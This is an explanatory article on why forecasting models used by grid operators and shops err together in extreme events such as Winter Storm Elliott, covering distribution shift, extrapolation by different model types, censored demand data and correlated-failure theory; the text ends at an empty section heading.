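# Learned forecasting and control models failing together during extreme events

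## What it means for learned models to fail together

Grid operators, shops, delivery firms and vehicle fleets have to act before they know what demand will be, and many of them estimate it with models fitted to past data. When conditions leave the range of that data, the models of separate organisations can err at the same time and in the same direction. On 23 December 2022, for example, as Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States, most of the grid operators at the centre of it had forecast too little electricity demand for the day. Staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, carried out the official investigation. Their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that most neighbouring operators were in emergency at the same time and had no energy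 to share.

A learned model is any model, from a linear regression to a neural network, whose parameters come from past data. For example, a parameter might be the number of megawatts (MW) by which electricity demand rises for each extra degree of heat. For PJM, the grid operator for 13 US states and the District of Columbia, that number was about 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit on the hottest days between July 2021 and July 2022. An operator, such as a grid operator, a retailer or a delivery firm, is an organisation that runs part of a larger system and makes its own forecasts.

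Few operators act on a model's output alone. In a training presentation, PJM (2023) said that its hourly forecast comes from several neural networks, along with algorithms that search the records for similar past days. The inputs are past demand and weather, a weighted average of forecasts from three weather vendors, the day of the week and a marker for holidays. Dispatchers then adjust the result by hand throughout their shift, so the forecast PJM acts on is partly human judgement.

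### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was fitted to and the conditions it is used in. In a demand forecast, the inputs X are variables such as temperature, hour and day of the week, and the outcome Y is demand. In covariate shift, the inputs leave their usual range, so P(X) changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the image's brightness and contrast are unlike anything in the training data.

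In concept shift, the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts changes, even if the inputs look ordinary. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. Once the city's traffic patterns change, the same counts can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes. A slower shift occurs in electricity demand. Grid operators see the output of rooftop solar panels only as reduced demand, and as the panels spread, midday demand on April days in PJM's Mid-Atlantic area fell between 2016 and 2023. Regular refitting can keep a model up to date with a gradual change like that, but not with one that happens in a single day.

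(Usage varies. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reserves "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes that the model never saw in training, which has little bearing on demand forecasts.)

Covariate shift and concept shift are hard to tell apart in extreme events. To claim that the relation between temperature and demand changed at an unprecedented temperature, one has to know what the relation was at that temperature before, and the old data contain no such day. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that where new inputs lie outside the old data, the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined and impossible to estimate. The paper proposes a replacement that stays well defined. An operator often cannot tell from its own data whether households changed their behavior in a record cold snap or followed the same relation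 as before into a temperature range not previously observed.

### From forecast to action

A wrong forecast does damage only when someone acts on it. Grid operators use the day-ahead forecast of hourly demand to choose which power plants will run the next day. PJM schedules the cheapest set of plants that can meet the forecast demand, plus a reserve in case some break down.

According to PJM, scheduling starts with the day-ahead market, which picks enough generation to match the demand that buyers have bid for. PJM then adds plants if its own load forecast and reserve target require more. The forecast affects market clearing only indirectly, because members often use it to plan their bids, according to PJM's *Load Forecasting Supports Reliability and Efficiency* (2024). The bids and the forecast may therefore share a mistake, even though they could in principle check each other.

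The choice has to be made early because most plants are slow to start. The US Energy Information Administration's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020) reports that most hydroelectric turbines go from cold to full output in under ten minutes. Most combined-cycle gas plants, which make up more US capacity than any other technology, need one to twelve hours, and almost all nuclear plants need more than twelve.

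US pipelines schedule gas by the "gas day", which starts at 9 a.m. Central time, and customers must order ahead. FERC and NERC found that during Winter Storm Elliott, many gas-fired units had no fuel arranged in advance, and by the time the grid operator called on them, no gas was available.

In cold weather, some decisions come even earlier. *Resource Scheduling Prior to the Day-Ahead Energy Market* (Ciabattoni, 2026) describes a PJM process that begins with an alert three to seven days ahead. PJM then schedules plants that are at risk from cold or uncertain fuel before the day-ahead market clears, using its load forecast as one input. A plant that needs more than 24 hours' start or notice is bound by its offer, while faster plants can revise theirs until 11:00 on the day before. Decisions to run plants that need longer notice rely on older forecasts.

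Overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG told S&P Global (2023) that an overestimate may commit plants that nobody needs, whereas an underestimate leaves out plants with long start-up times that would have been useful. By the time the operator discovers an underestimate, it can only call on plants that start quickly. If those run out and nobody can sell it power, the operator has to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off customers to keep the grid from collapsing.

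A shop follows the same sequence when it orders goods. It takes its sales forecast for the coming days, subtracts the stock on the shelf and on the way, and orders the difference. Suppose it expects to sell 20 packs of flour a day and a delivery takes three days. It reorders when 80 packs are left, enough to cover the 60 it expects to sell during the wait plus a margin of 20. If demand jumps to 60 packs a day right after it reorders, the shelf is empty after a day and a third. The delivery is still more than a day and a half away, and the shop chose its size using the old forecast. A larger order placed as soon as the shop notices the surge will arrive even later, and only if the supplier, which also stocked up based on a forecast, has enough flour.

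### Common-mode failure and cascade

Engineers use the term common-mode failure for several units failing in the same way, at about the same time, from one shared cause. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, also requires a single event or cause. In forecasting, this means that several operators all underestimate or all overestimate demand for the same reason. The reason may be an outside event, such as a storm unlike anything in anyone's data, or it may lie in the models themselves. Itron, a software company, told S&P Global that its product is used to forecast about 65% of the peak load of the nine North American grid operators. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar models.

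Some definitions are looser. IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that follows a technical report on safety systems, counts failures that occur in the same way even if their causes differ. By that definition, Texas belongs with the other December 2022 cases because its grid operator, ERCOT, also underestimated demand. But an ERCOT spokesperson told S&P Global that, after a software upgrade, its forecasts had counted the effect of the holidays twice. Itron, which supplied the upgrade, denied that the software was at fault and said ERCOT had relied on other forecasts during the storm. Either way, a mistake in setting up one operator's system is not evidence that learned models generally fail in extreme cold, so the stricter definition excludes the part of ERCOT's error that came from such a mistake.

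In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. NERC defines it as an uncontrolled, successive loss of parts of the system after an incident at any location (reproduced in ps-wiki's *Cascading*). A transmission line trips, and its current moves to other lines, which overload and trip in turn. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (2008), by an IEEE task force, calls this the typical cause of large blackouts. The engineer Ian Dobson explained why in an article from Iowa State University: twenty independent failures at the same moment are "vanishingly unlikely", whereas in a cascade each failure makes the next more likely. His contrast omits failures that share a cause, as when one storm makes twenty forecasts miss together, so that the misses are not independent even though none causes another.

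Without the first failure, the later failures in a cascade would not have happened, whereas in a common-mode failure the other operators' forecasts would have been just as wrong. Isolating operators from one another can therefore stop a cascade, but it does not correct forecasts that were all too low to begin with. A common-mode failure can also lead to a cascade, as when an operator that underestimated demand buys power from a neighbour whose forecast was also low, leaving the neighbour with less for itself.

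### When a neighbour can help

The North American grid is divided among balancing authorities, each of which must keep electricity supply and demand equal within its own area. Transmission lines connect these areas, so an authority that runs short can normally buy power from another, and none needs to own enough plants to cover every possible day. This arrangement depends on shortages happening at different times. If two authorities each ran short on one day in a hundred for unrelated reasons, both would be short on one day in ten thousand. If the same storms caused both shortages, both would be short on close to one day in a hundred.

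Operators count on imported power when they plan. Before the winter of 2022–23, according to FERC and NERC, one balancing authority assumed it could buy 1,000 MW, and another calculated that in a severe winter peak it would fall short of its own needs even after paying customers to use less. In the cold spells of 2018 and 2021, distant areas that the worst of the cold had missed or not yet reached had spare plants, and could send power as far as the transmission lines allowed. Winter Storm Elliott covered too much ground at once for that to work as well. Even so, the help available changed within hours. PJM sent emergency energy to the Tennessee Valley Authority on the morning of 23 December and was cutting exports by the evening.

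An operator with too much power can help a neighbour with too little, so the direction of a forecast error matters as much as its size. Forecast error here is actual demand minus forecast demand, as a percentage of actual demand, so a positive error means that the operator underestimated demand. Published figures often use other conventions. Sotkiewicz, in slides on PJM's performance, gives the error of one forecast for the morning of 24 December as −8.62%, which becomes +8.62% under this convention. Some sources divide by forecast demand instead, which makes the same underestimate look slightly larger. FERC and NERC average the absolute errors, which removes the sign, so an operator whose forecast was 8% too low gets the same score as one whose forecast was 8% too high.

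### Three claims and the comparison each needs

Accounts of an extreme event tend to conflate three claims: that the event surprised everyone, that the models made the surprise worse, and that model errors caused the physical failure. Readers can then easily take evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

Shared surprise is the easiest to check. One can compare many operators' forecasts for the same days with what happened, then compare the errors with each operator's usual errors, which for many balancing authorities are near or below 3%. One also has to specify what was surprising. The National Weather Service was warning of severe cold by 14 December 2022, nine days before the worst of it, so the storm itself surprised nobody who read the outlook. Demand did surprise operators, though not everywhere. ISO New England forecast its peak accurately, and its spokesperson suggested to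 S&P Global that the region relies less on electric heating and that temperatures there may have stayed closer to normal.

To show that the models added to the error, researchers need to compare them with a simpler rule, an experienced forecaster or a model fitted to other data, given the same information at the same time. They can do this afterwards with a retrospective test, running a model on past data that it was not fitted to. Grid operators use a narrower test called a backcast, in which they rerun a forecast with the temperatures that actually occurred. The balancing authorities that tried this after Elliott found their forecasts were still off, so bad weather forecasts explained only part of the error. The backcasts did not show whether another method would have done better. Two of the eight balancing authorities in the FERC and NERC comparison had added a margin to their forecasts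 by hand, and those two had the lowest errors on 24 December. This suggests that another method could have done better, but an extra margin is bound to look good on a day when nearly all the other forecasts are too low, and the same practice would produce overestimates in an ordinary week.

The claim about physical failure depends on whether more plants would have started in time and kept running if the forecast had been correct. PJM's own report on the storm (2023) points to generators as the main problem. PJM had about 158,000 MW of capacity scheduled or on call for 23 December, against a forecast peak of 127,000 MW and an actual peak of 136,000 MW. On paper, that was ample even for the actual demand, and the emergency arose because so many plants failed to run. But some of the gas plants that failed had no commitment from the day-ahead market and had bought no gas, and a higher forecast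 might have led PJM to call on them while gas was still for sale. How many of them would then have run depends on frozen equipment and pipeline pressure, which records of forecast errors do not include.

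## Why a model fitted to normal periods errs in extreme ones

Fitting a model means finding the parameters that minimize its total error over past data, and most past days are ordinary. In ten years of records, a three-day storm covers only three of about 3,650 days. Parameters that do a little better on the other days can have a lower total error even if they do much worse in the storm.

### Average error and worst error

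Many models minimise squared error, (y − ŷ)², where y is the outcome and ŷ the forecast. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one day missed by 8,000 MW counts as much as 64 days missed by 1,000 MW. But it also pulls forecasts towards the middle, because the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*). If there is a one-in-ten chance of a storm that would add 10,000 MW to demand, the best forecast by this measure adds 1,000 MW, which is far too little if the storm comes. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI weather models with a physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The AI models predicted records too rarely. The physics-based model predicted them more often but also gave more false alarms.

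Developers can give rare events more weight during training. More than 90% of the training samples for HRRRCast, a regional weather model, were low-intensity events. According to *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), its developers therefore weighted rare, intense rain and radar echoes up to three times as heavily as common ones. Reweighting cannot help with conditions absent from the training data.

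Forecasters often report the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a percentage of actual demand. This average can hide large errors on a few days. A model that misses by 2% on 360 days and by 15% on the other five scores 2.2% for the year, close to the 2% it would score if it missed by 2% every day. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) found the same problem in ocean forecasts, where errors for unusually high or low temperatures and water levels were generally larger than the overall error.

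Models with nearly equal average errors can also require very different reserves. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, Hong and Lee (2026), who work at the company Gramm AI, forecast California's electricity demand a day ahead and calculated the spare capacity needed to cover each model's underestimates in 99.5% of cases. Two models had mean errors of 3.86% and 3.84%, but the first required a reserve of 12.75% of the forecast and the second 17.45%. Part of the gap comes from bias, since the first model's forecasts were on average 508 MW too high and the second's 326 MW too low. A developer can therefore reduce the calculated reserve by forecasting too much demand. Retraining cut one model's requirement from 28.7% to 13.8%, but left its forecasts 1,862 MW too high on average.

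Percentage errors can make a model look more accurate at high demand even when it misses by more. Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, tested day-ahead forecasts for British low-voltage feeders, the local lines that supply groups of customers. They measured errors as a fraction of each feeder's recent peak. The model that did best at high demand had an error of 0.138 then and 0.091 at other times. As percentages of actual demand, the same errors were 16% and 23%. The percentage was lower at high demand only because the divisor was larger. A plain average of the previous seven days had the lowest overall error of any method on these feeders, but the highest error at high demand.

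Peaks are not always harder to forecast, however. For whole postal-code areas in Switzerland, the best model did slightly better at high demand than at other times. Demand counted as high if it was at least 80% of the recent peak, which happens on many ordinary days, so the models had plenty of examples to learn from.

Judging models only on extreme days rewards exaggeration. If the score counts only days with a record cold snap, a forecaster who predicts one every day is not penalized for the false alarms. Biegert and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, a term from earlier work.

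### Outside the range of the data

A day colder than any in the record has no effect on how a model is fitted. The model's forecast for such a day depends on how its formula extends beyond the data, which differs between types of model.

A decision tree sorts past days into groups by thresholds, such as whether they were colder than 24°F, and forecasts a new day's demand as the average for the group it falls into. According to *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), the possible thresholds lie midway between neighbouring observations. No threshold can lie below the coldest day on record, so the tree gives every colder day the same forecast as that one.

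A random forest averages many such trees. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, give a short proof that it can never forecast a record. Each forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes Yᵢ, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, so

min Yᵢ ≤ Ŷ ≤ max Yᵢ.

One study tested a random forest on Iowa corn yields, which were rising over the years and in some summers were exposed to hotter and drier weather than any in the training data. For 2015, its error was just over 10% larger than that of a linear regression. A random forest trained on Texas electricity demand could in principle forecast demand as high as on the hottest summer afternoon, but in a record freeze it forecasts only as much as was needed on the coldest days in its training data.

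Boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. The sum can go slightly beyond past outcomes, but each tree predicts a constant beyond its last threshold, so the sum also becomes constant. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes tree models' inability to forecast beyond their training range as an important limitation. One remedy it discusses is to replace the constant in each group with a small linear regression. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a regression first and use the forest only for what the regression leaves unexplained.

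A linear regression extends the same slope beyond the data it was fitted to. This is better than a flat forecast while demand keeps rising at a similar rate, but it overshoots once every heater is running at full power, because further cold then makes houses colder without raising demand. More flexible curves can even get the direction of the change wrong. *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand* (2025) fitted two models of household demand, and one predicted that people would use less electricity as the temperature fell below −13.3°C (8°F), which the paper rightly calls implausible.

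Outside the range of their training data, common neural networks make predictions that lie close to a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the network's output consists of straight pieces joined together. They trained networks on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. The researchers also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope at distance t from the origin differs from a constant by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

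That constant depends on the training data and can be wrong even where the true relation is a straight line. The networks reliably extended a straight-line relation only when the training data spread out in every direction. Errors were much larger if one input never varied or took only negative values. A load model fitted to cold days and to windy days may therefore go wrong on the first day that is both cold and windy.

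Networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated well only when the true function had that shape too. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the predictions of image and text networks often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that is the average of the training outcomes. A load model that did this in a storm would forecast demand for an average day, which is worse than the tree's forecast of demand for a very cold day. But Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with very many dimensions, and a demand model that uses a few weather variables, the calendar and past demand is closer to what Xu and colleagues tested. *Engression* (2023) says network predictions outside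 the training data tend to become "uncontrollable", which is fair in that the person fitting the network does not choose the slope.

Pre-training on a wide range of data does not remove the problem. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pre-trained models on loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. The models were generally less accurate on groups unlike the examples they had been given, by up to 0.06 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The losses were modest, but the tasks were yes-or-no questions about new groups of people, and none required forecasting a value higher than any in the record.

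### A storm at 5°F

In a hypothetical example, an operator has fitted its models to winters in which the temperature never fell below 20°F and demand rose by 400 MW for each degree the temperature fell. A storm then lowers the temperature to 5°F. Below 20°F, demand rises by 550 MW per degree because backup electric heating switches on.

| Temperature | Actual rise in demand from 20°F (MW) | Rise forecast by the straight line (MW) | Missed by the straight line (MW) | Missed by the tree (MW) |
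|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°F | 2,750 | 2,000 | 750 | 2,750 |
| 10°F | 5,500 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| 5°F | 8,250 | 6,000 | 2,250 | 8,250 |

The tree forecasts no rise at all, so it misses the whole 8,250 MW. Of that, 6,000 MW comes from its flatness and 2,250 MW from the backup heaters. The straight line avoids the first error and makes the second in full. (A real tree would do slightly worse, because its coldest group also contains days a little warmer than 20°F.)

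Both forecasts are too low because neither model includes the backup heaters, and nothing in the data could have revealed them. Averaging the forecasts helps little, since the average is still 5,250 MW too low. If two neighbouring operators each used a different one of these models, both would be short of power on the same morning.

A heat pump moves heat indoors from outside and normally delivers more heat than the electricity it uses, but this advantage shrinks as the air outside gets colder. When the pump cannot keep up, electric resistance heaters make up the difference, and they deliver only one unit of heat per unit of electricity. Most heat pumps shut off below some threshold, such as 0°F, and leave all the heating to the backup. Skiles, Rhodes and Webber (2024), in *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls*, simulated Texas in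 2021 with air-source heat pumps in all its buildings. The heat pumps lowered daily peak demand on every day of the year except in the week of Winter Storm Uri. On 16 February, the peak was 117.5 GW with heat pumps and 88.7 GW with the existing heating. Someone who had studied only the other 51 weeks would have concluded that heat pumps always reduce the peak.

### When the weather is normal and behaviour is not

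The storm causes a covariate shift. The heaters would always have switched on at 5°F, but the temperature had never fallen that far. An operator can at least detect this shift in advance, with a simple check of whether tomorrow's forecast temperature is outside the range of the training data.

Checking whether the inputs resemble the training data would not detect a lockdown. The data include many mild Tuesdays in March, but offices were open on all of them. This change in the relationship between inputs and demand is called concept shift, and it makes the differences between model families almost irrelevant. A decision tree, a linear model and a neural network that use only weather and the calendar will all forecast normal Tuesday demand, which will be too high.

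The usual way to let a model detect such changes is to include recent demand as an input. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a model that used demand from the day before and the week before. The model still kept overestimating demand, and its average error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month.

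A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a model forecasts demand as a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on the normal level for the date and weather, 40% on the previous day's demand and 20% on demand a week earlier. Demand then drops overnight from 50,000 MW to 42,000 MW and stays there.

- On the first day, all three parts still reflect the old level, and the forecast is 8,000 MW too high.
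- From the second day to the seventh, yesterday's demand carries 40% of the drop into the forecast, which is then 4,800 MW too high.
- From the eighth day, last week's demand adds another 20%. The forecast stays 3,200 MW too high until someone refits the model.

If demand instead falls by 100 MW a week, the same model's forecast is less than 200 MW too high after a month. When a storm arrives overnight, the mild day before it lowers the first forecast just as demand jumps. When the thaw comes, the storm's high demand raises the forecast.

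The French model also had difficulty because it had estimated from normal weeks how demand on each day of the week relates to demand the day before, including the usual jump from Sunday to Monday. During the lockdown, working days came to resemble Saturdays. When Obst and colleagues adjusted the model to the new data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell for working days, most of all for Mondays, and rose for Saturdays.

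Operators can re-estimate a model every day and give recent days more weight. One method in the French study multiplies the squared error from day s by e^(−μ(t−s)) when forecasting day t, so the weight on old data falls faster when μ is larger. Obst and colleagues describe the choice of μ as a trade-off between reacting quickly to a change and performing well in stable periods. Fast adaptation has another drawback for rare weather, because a model that adapts within weeks gives almost no weight to the last severe freeze, which may have been several winters ago.

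### Outcomes that the event hides

One might expect a model to do better the second time, once the storm is in its data. But blackouts and empty shelves keep the outcome from being recorded properly. An operator records the electricity it delivered, and that equals demand only if supply was sufficient:

recorded demand = min(actual demand, available supply).

In the invented storm, suppose the operator was short of supply and cut off 3,000 MW of demand at 5°F. Recorded demand then rises by 5,250 MW between 20°F and 5°F, or 350 MW per degree. The true increase is 550 MW per degree, and the old model assumed 400. If the operator adds this day to its data without correcting for the cutoff, the new model will forecast even less demand in deep cold than the old model, whose forecast was already too low.

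The correction is uncertain too. ERCOT estimated that Texas demand during Winter Storm Uri would have peaked at 76,819 MW without load shedding. The hourly estimates that Skiles and colleagues used came from rerunning ERCOT's load forecast with the actual weather, so they carry over any error in how that forecast handles extreme cold. Their own simulation of the existing buildings gave peaks of 87.3 GW and 88.7 GW on the two worst days, more than 10 GW higher. In *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky*, Gruber, Gauster and colleagues (2021) used a linear regression on past load. Their estimated peak was about 4 GW below ERCOT's forecasts, and they call their estimates conservative. The studies agree much better on the total undelivered electricity, at 1.19 and 1.23 million MWh, but a day-ahead model needs the demand for each hour, which no meter recorded.

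A shop cannot sell more than it has in stock. In the earlier example, a shop has 80 packs of flour when customers suddenly want 60 a day instead of the usual 20. It sells 60 packs on the first day, 20 on the second and none on the third. Customers wanted 180 packs over the three days, but the shop recorded sales of only 80, or about 27 a day. A model fitted to those sales would estimate that demand rose by a third, when it actually tripled. If some customers bought rice instead, the model would also overestimate the normal demand for rice.

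Leaving out the days with blackouts or empty shelves avoids the false figures, but it also removes the only extreme days in the data. A more careful method keeps those days and fits the model on the assumption that demand was at least the recorded amount. This requires the shop to record when the shelf was empty, and the grid operator to record how much load it shed. The grid operator's figure can still be unreliable. Skiles and colleagues note that ERCOT's data give the cuts it requested, and that utilities may have disconnected more because they cannot control such cuts finely.

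## Theory of why separate operators make the same error at once

Operators hold spare capacity to cover forecast errors. They need less in total if they share it, because on an ordinary day one operator's underestimate often coincides with another's overestimate. The more strongly their errors are correlated, the less capacity they save by sharing.

### Shared and private errors

Suppose that n operators each forecast demand in their own area. Operator i's error, in MW, is

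eᵢ = b + s + pᵢ.

The bias b is the same for every operator on every day. The shared part s varies from day to day but is the same for all operators on any one day. The private part pᵢ is unrelated to s and to the other operators' private parts. Both s and pᵢ average zero, with standard deviations σₛ and σₚ. Each operator's error then has variance σ² = σₛ² + σₚ², and the correlation between any two operators' errors is ρ = σₛ²/σ².

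In the total error, the private parts partly cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to n. The shared part appears n times over, and its variance grows with n²:

Var(total) = n²σₛ² + nσₚ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

In this example, ten operators each have 10,000 MW of demand and unbiased forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of about 949 MW. If they are also normally distributed, a pooled reserve of three times that, 2,846 MW, is too small on about 0.1% of days. The table shows how the same reserve performs when the errors are correlated.

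| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total (MW) | Chance that 2,846 MW is too little | Reserve needed to keep the chance at 0.1% (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 949 | 0.1% | 2,846 |
| 0.1 | 1,308 | 1.5% | 3,923 |
| 0.5 | 2,225 | 10% | 6,675 |
| 0.8 | 2,717 | 15% | 8,150 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 17% | 9,000 |

If each operator held its own reserve to the same standard, the ten would need 9,000 MW. Pooling saves more than two-thirds of that when errors are independent, but only about a tenth at a correlation of 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.1, which an analyst might dismiss as negligible, makes a shortage about eleven times as likely. (All of this assumes that the transmission lines can carry the reserve wherever it is needed.)

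Pooling does not reduce a shared bias. If each forecast is on average 200 MW too low and the errors are otherwise independent, the total is on average 2,000 MW too low, and the reserve falls short on about 19% of days. Adding operators makes this worse. With 100 operators, the same three-standard-deviation rule gives a reserve of 9,000 MW, but the total forecast is on average 20,000 MW too low.

The errors described in the previous section are harder to find and correct than a constant bias, because they appear only when conditions leave the range of the data. Suppose that the ten operators' errors are independent except on one day in 1,000, when a storm makes each of them underestimate demand by an extra 1,500 MW. Over the whole record, the correlation between two operators' errors is only about 0.02, but on the day of the storm the ten operators together are short by about 15,000 MW, more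 than five times the reserve. A correlation measured over ordinary years is therefore of little use for predicting how much help will be available in a storm.

### Four channels of dependence

Separate operators can make the same error for at least four reasons. They may face the same event, such as a lockdown that nobody could have foreseen when the forecasts were due. They may use the same inputs, especially weather forecasts. They may buy from the same supplier or use the same method. Their models may also have been trained on similar histories, such as records that cover the same run of mild winters.

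Neighbouring operators usually share all four channels, so similar errors do not show which one was responsible. Identifying it requires changing one channel at a time.

| Channel | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Same event | Compare forecasts made at the same time with unrelated methods and data | All of them miss by similar amounts |
| Same inputs | Rerun each model with the weather that actually occurred | Errors shrink and become less alike |
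| Same supplier or method | Run a different kind of model on the same data and inputs | The replacement misses by much less, or in the other direction |
| Similar histories | Refit the same model to a record that contains a comparable event | The error falls although the method is unchanged |

The backcasts after Winter Storm Elliott tested only the inputs, so the error they left unexplained could have come through any of the other channels. Using several weather vendors, as PJM does, protects against a mistake by one vendor, but not against a mistake in a physics-based or AI weather model that they all rely on.

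The channels also support different conclusions about the models. If the operators shared only the event, it surprised everyone, and no available model would have done better. If the error came from a shared method or history, the models made the surprise worse. None of the four tests can show that the error caused a physical failure.

The first channel is the hardest to establish, because some untried method might have foreseen the event. The last two have some experimental evidence, though it comes from tasks about people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divided the rate at which several models all failed the same person by the rate expected if their failures were unrelated. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures were no more common than expected. On three datasets from algorithmic fairness research, training the models on the same data reliably raised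 the ratio.

Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects on joint failures, which were more common when developers kept the model fixed and trained only a simple layer on top of it than when they adjusted the whole model to each task. Something similar may hold for forecasting software that several grid operators buy from one supplier. If each operator fits the software to its own demand, they won't necessarily make the same errors, although the supplier's choice of formula still determines how every copy extrapolates beyond the data it was fitted to.

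### Why independently built systems fail together

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that stop all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. If one component fails with probability Q, two fail together with probability

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

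In the earlier example, two balancing authorities each run short on one day in a hundred. If β = 0.1, both are short with probability 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one day in 925, compared with one in 10,000 if their shortages were independent. Nearly all of the risk comes from the first term, which stays the same however many authorities there are, so under this model ten of them would still all be short on about one day in 1,000.

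The beta-factor model is easy to use but does not explain why components fail together. Engineers estimate β from past failures, so if the record contains no extreme events, β does not account for them. In the model, a shared cause also stops either every component or none.

One explanation comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system goes by the majority of their answers. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes. Because N programs cost about N times as much as one, the method was used mainly in safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with it again.

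Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that hope fails even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For any particular input, two programs chosen independently both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, this becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

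The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure makes it more likely that the input was hard, and therefore that the other program failed too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. The easiest occurs 99% of the time, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare, but between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.00336% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing on the same input.

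The same reasoning applies to forecasting, with days in place of inputs. Suppose one day in a hundred is a storm day, and an operator has a 50% chance of making a dangerous underestimate on a storm day and a 0.5% chance on an ordinary day. It then makes such an error on about 1% of days. Two such operators make one together on about one day in 400, even though their errors are independent within each type of day.

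On a storm day, about half of these operators would still have an adequate forecast and might be able to help the rest. In the beta-factor model, by contrast, a shared cause affects every operator. The two models converge as θ approaches 1 on the hardest days, for instance because no operator's forecasting model includes backup heating.

Variation in difficulty across inputs also limits how much a majority vote helps. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the assumed variation in difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote is more likely to get that input wrong than a single program is. Similarly, the median of many demand forecasts is too low on a day when most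 of them are too low.

Since the trouble comes from everyone finding the same inputs hard, one remedy is to build the systems in deliberately different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

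P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood reached the same conclusion for hardware, where the chance of failure varies with the operating environment.

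Forecasters therefore need methods that make their large errors on different days, and a difference in mathematics does not guarantee that. The decision tree and the straight line in the earlier storm example are very different models, yet both gave forecasts that were too low at 5°F. A model of how buildings lose heat might have complemented either one better, because it can represent the backup heaters without data from a past day at 5°F.

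These models treat failure as yes or no, so they would count two operators that miss in opposite directions as a joint failure, even though their errors would cancel on a grid. The theory explains why large errors occur on the same days. Their shared sign needs another explanation, such as an effect that the forecasts leave out and that always raises demand.

### Two tests of independence

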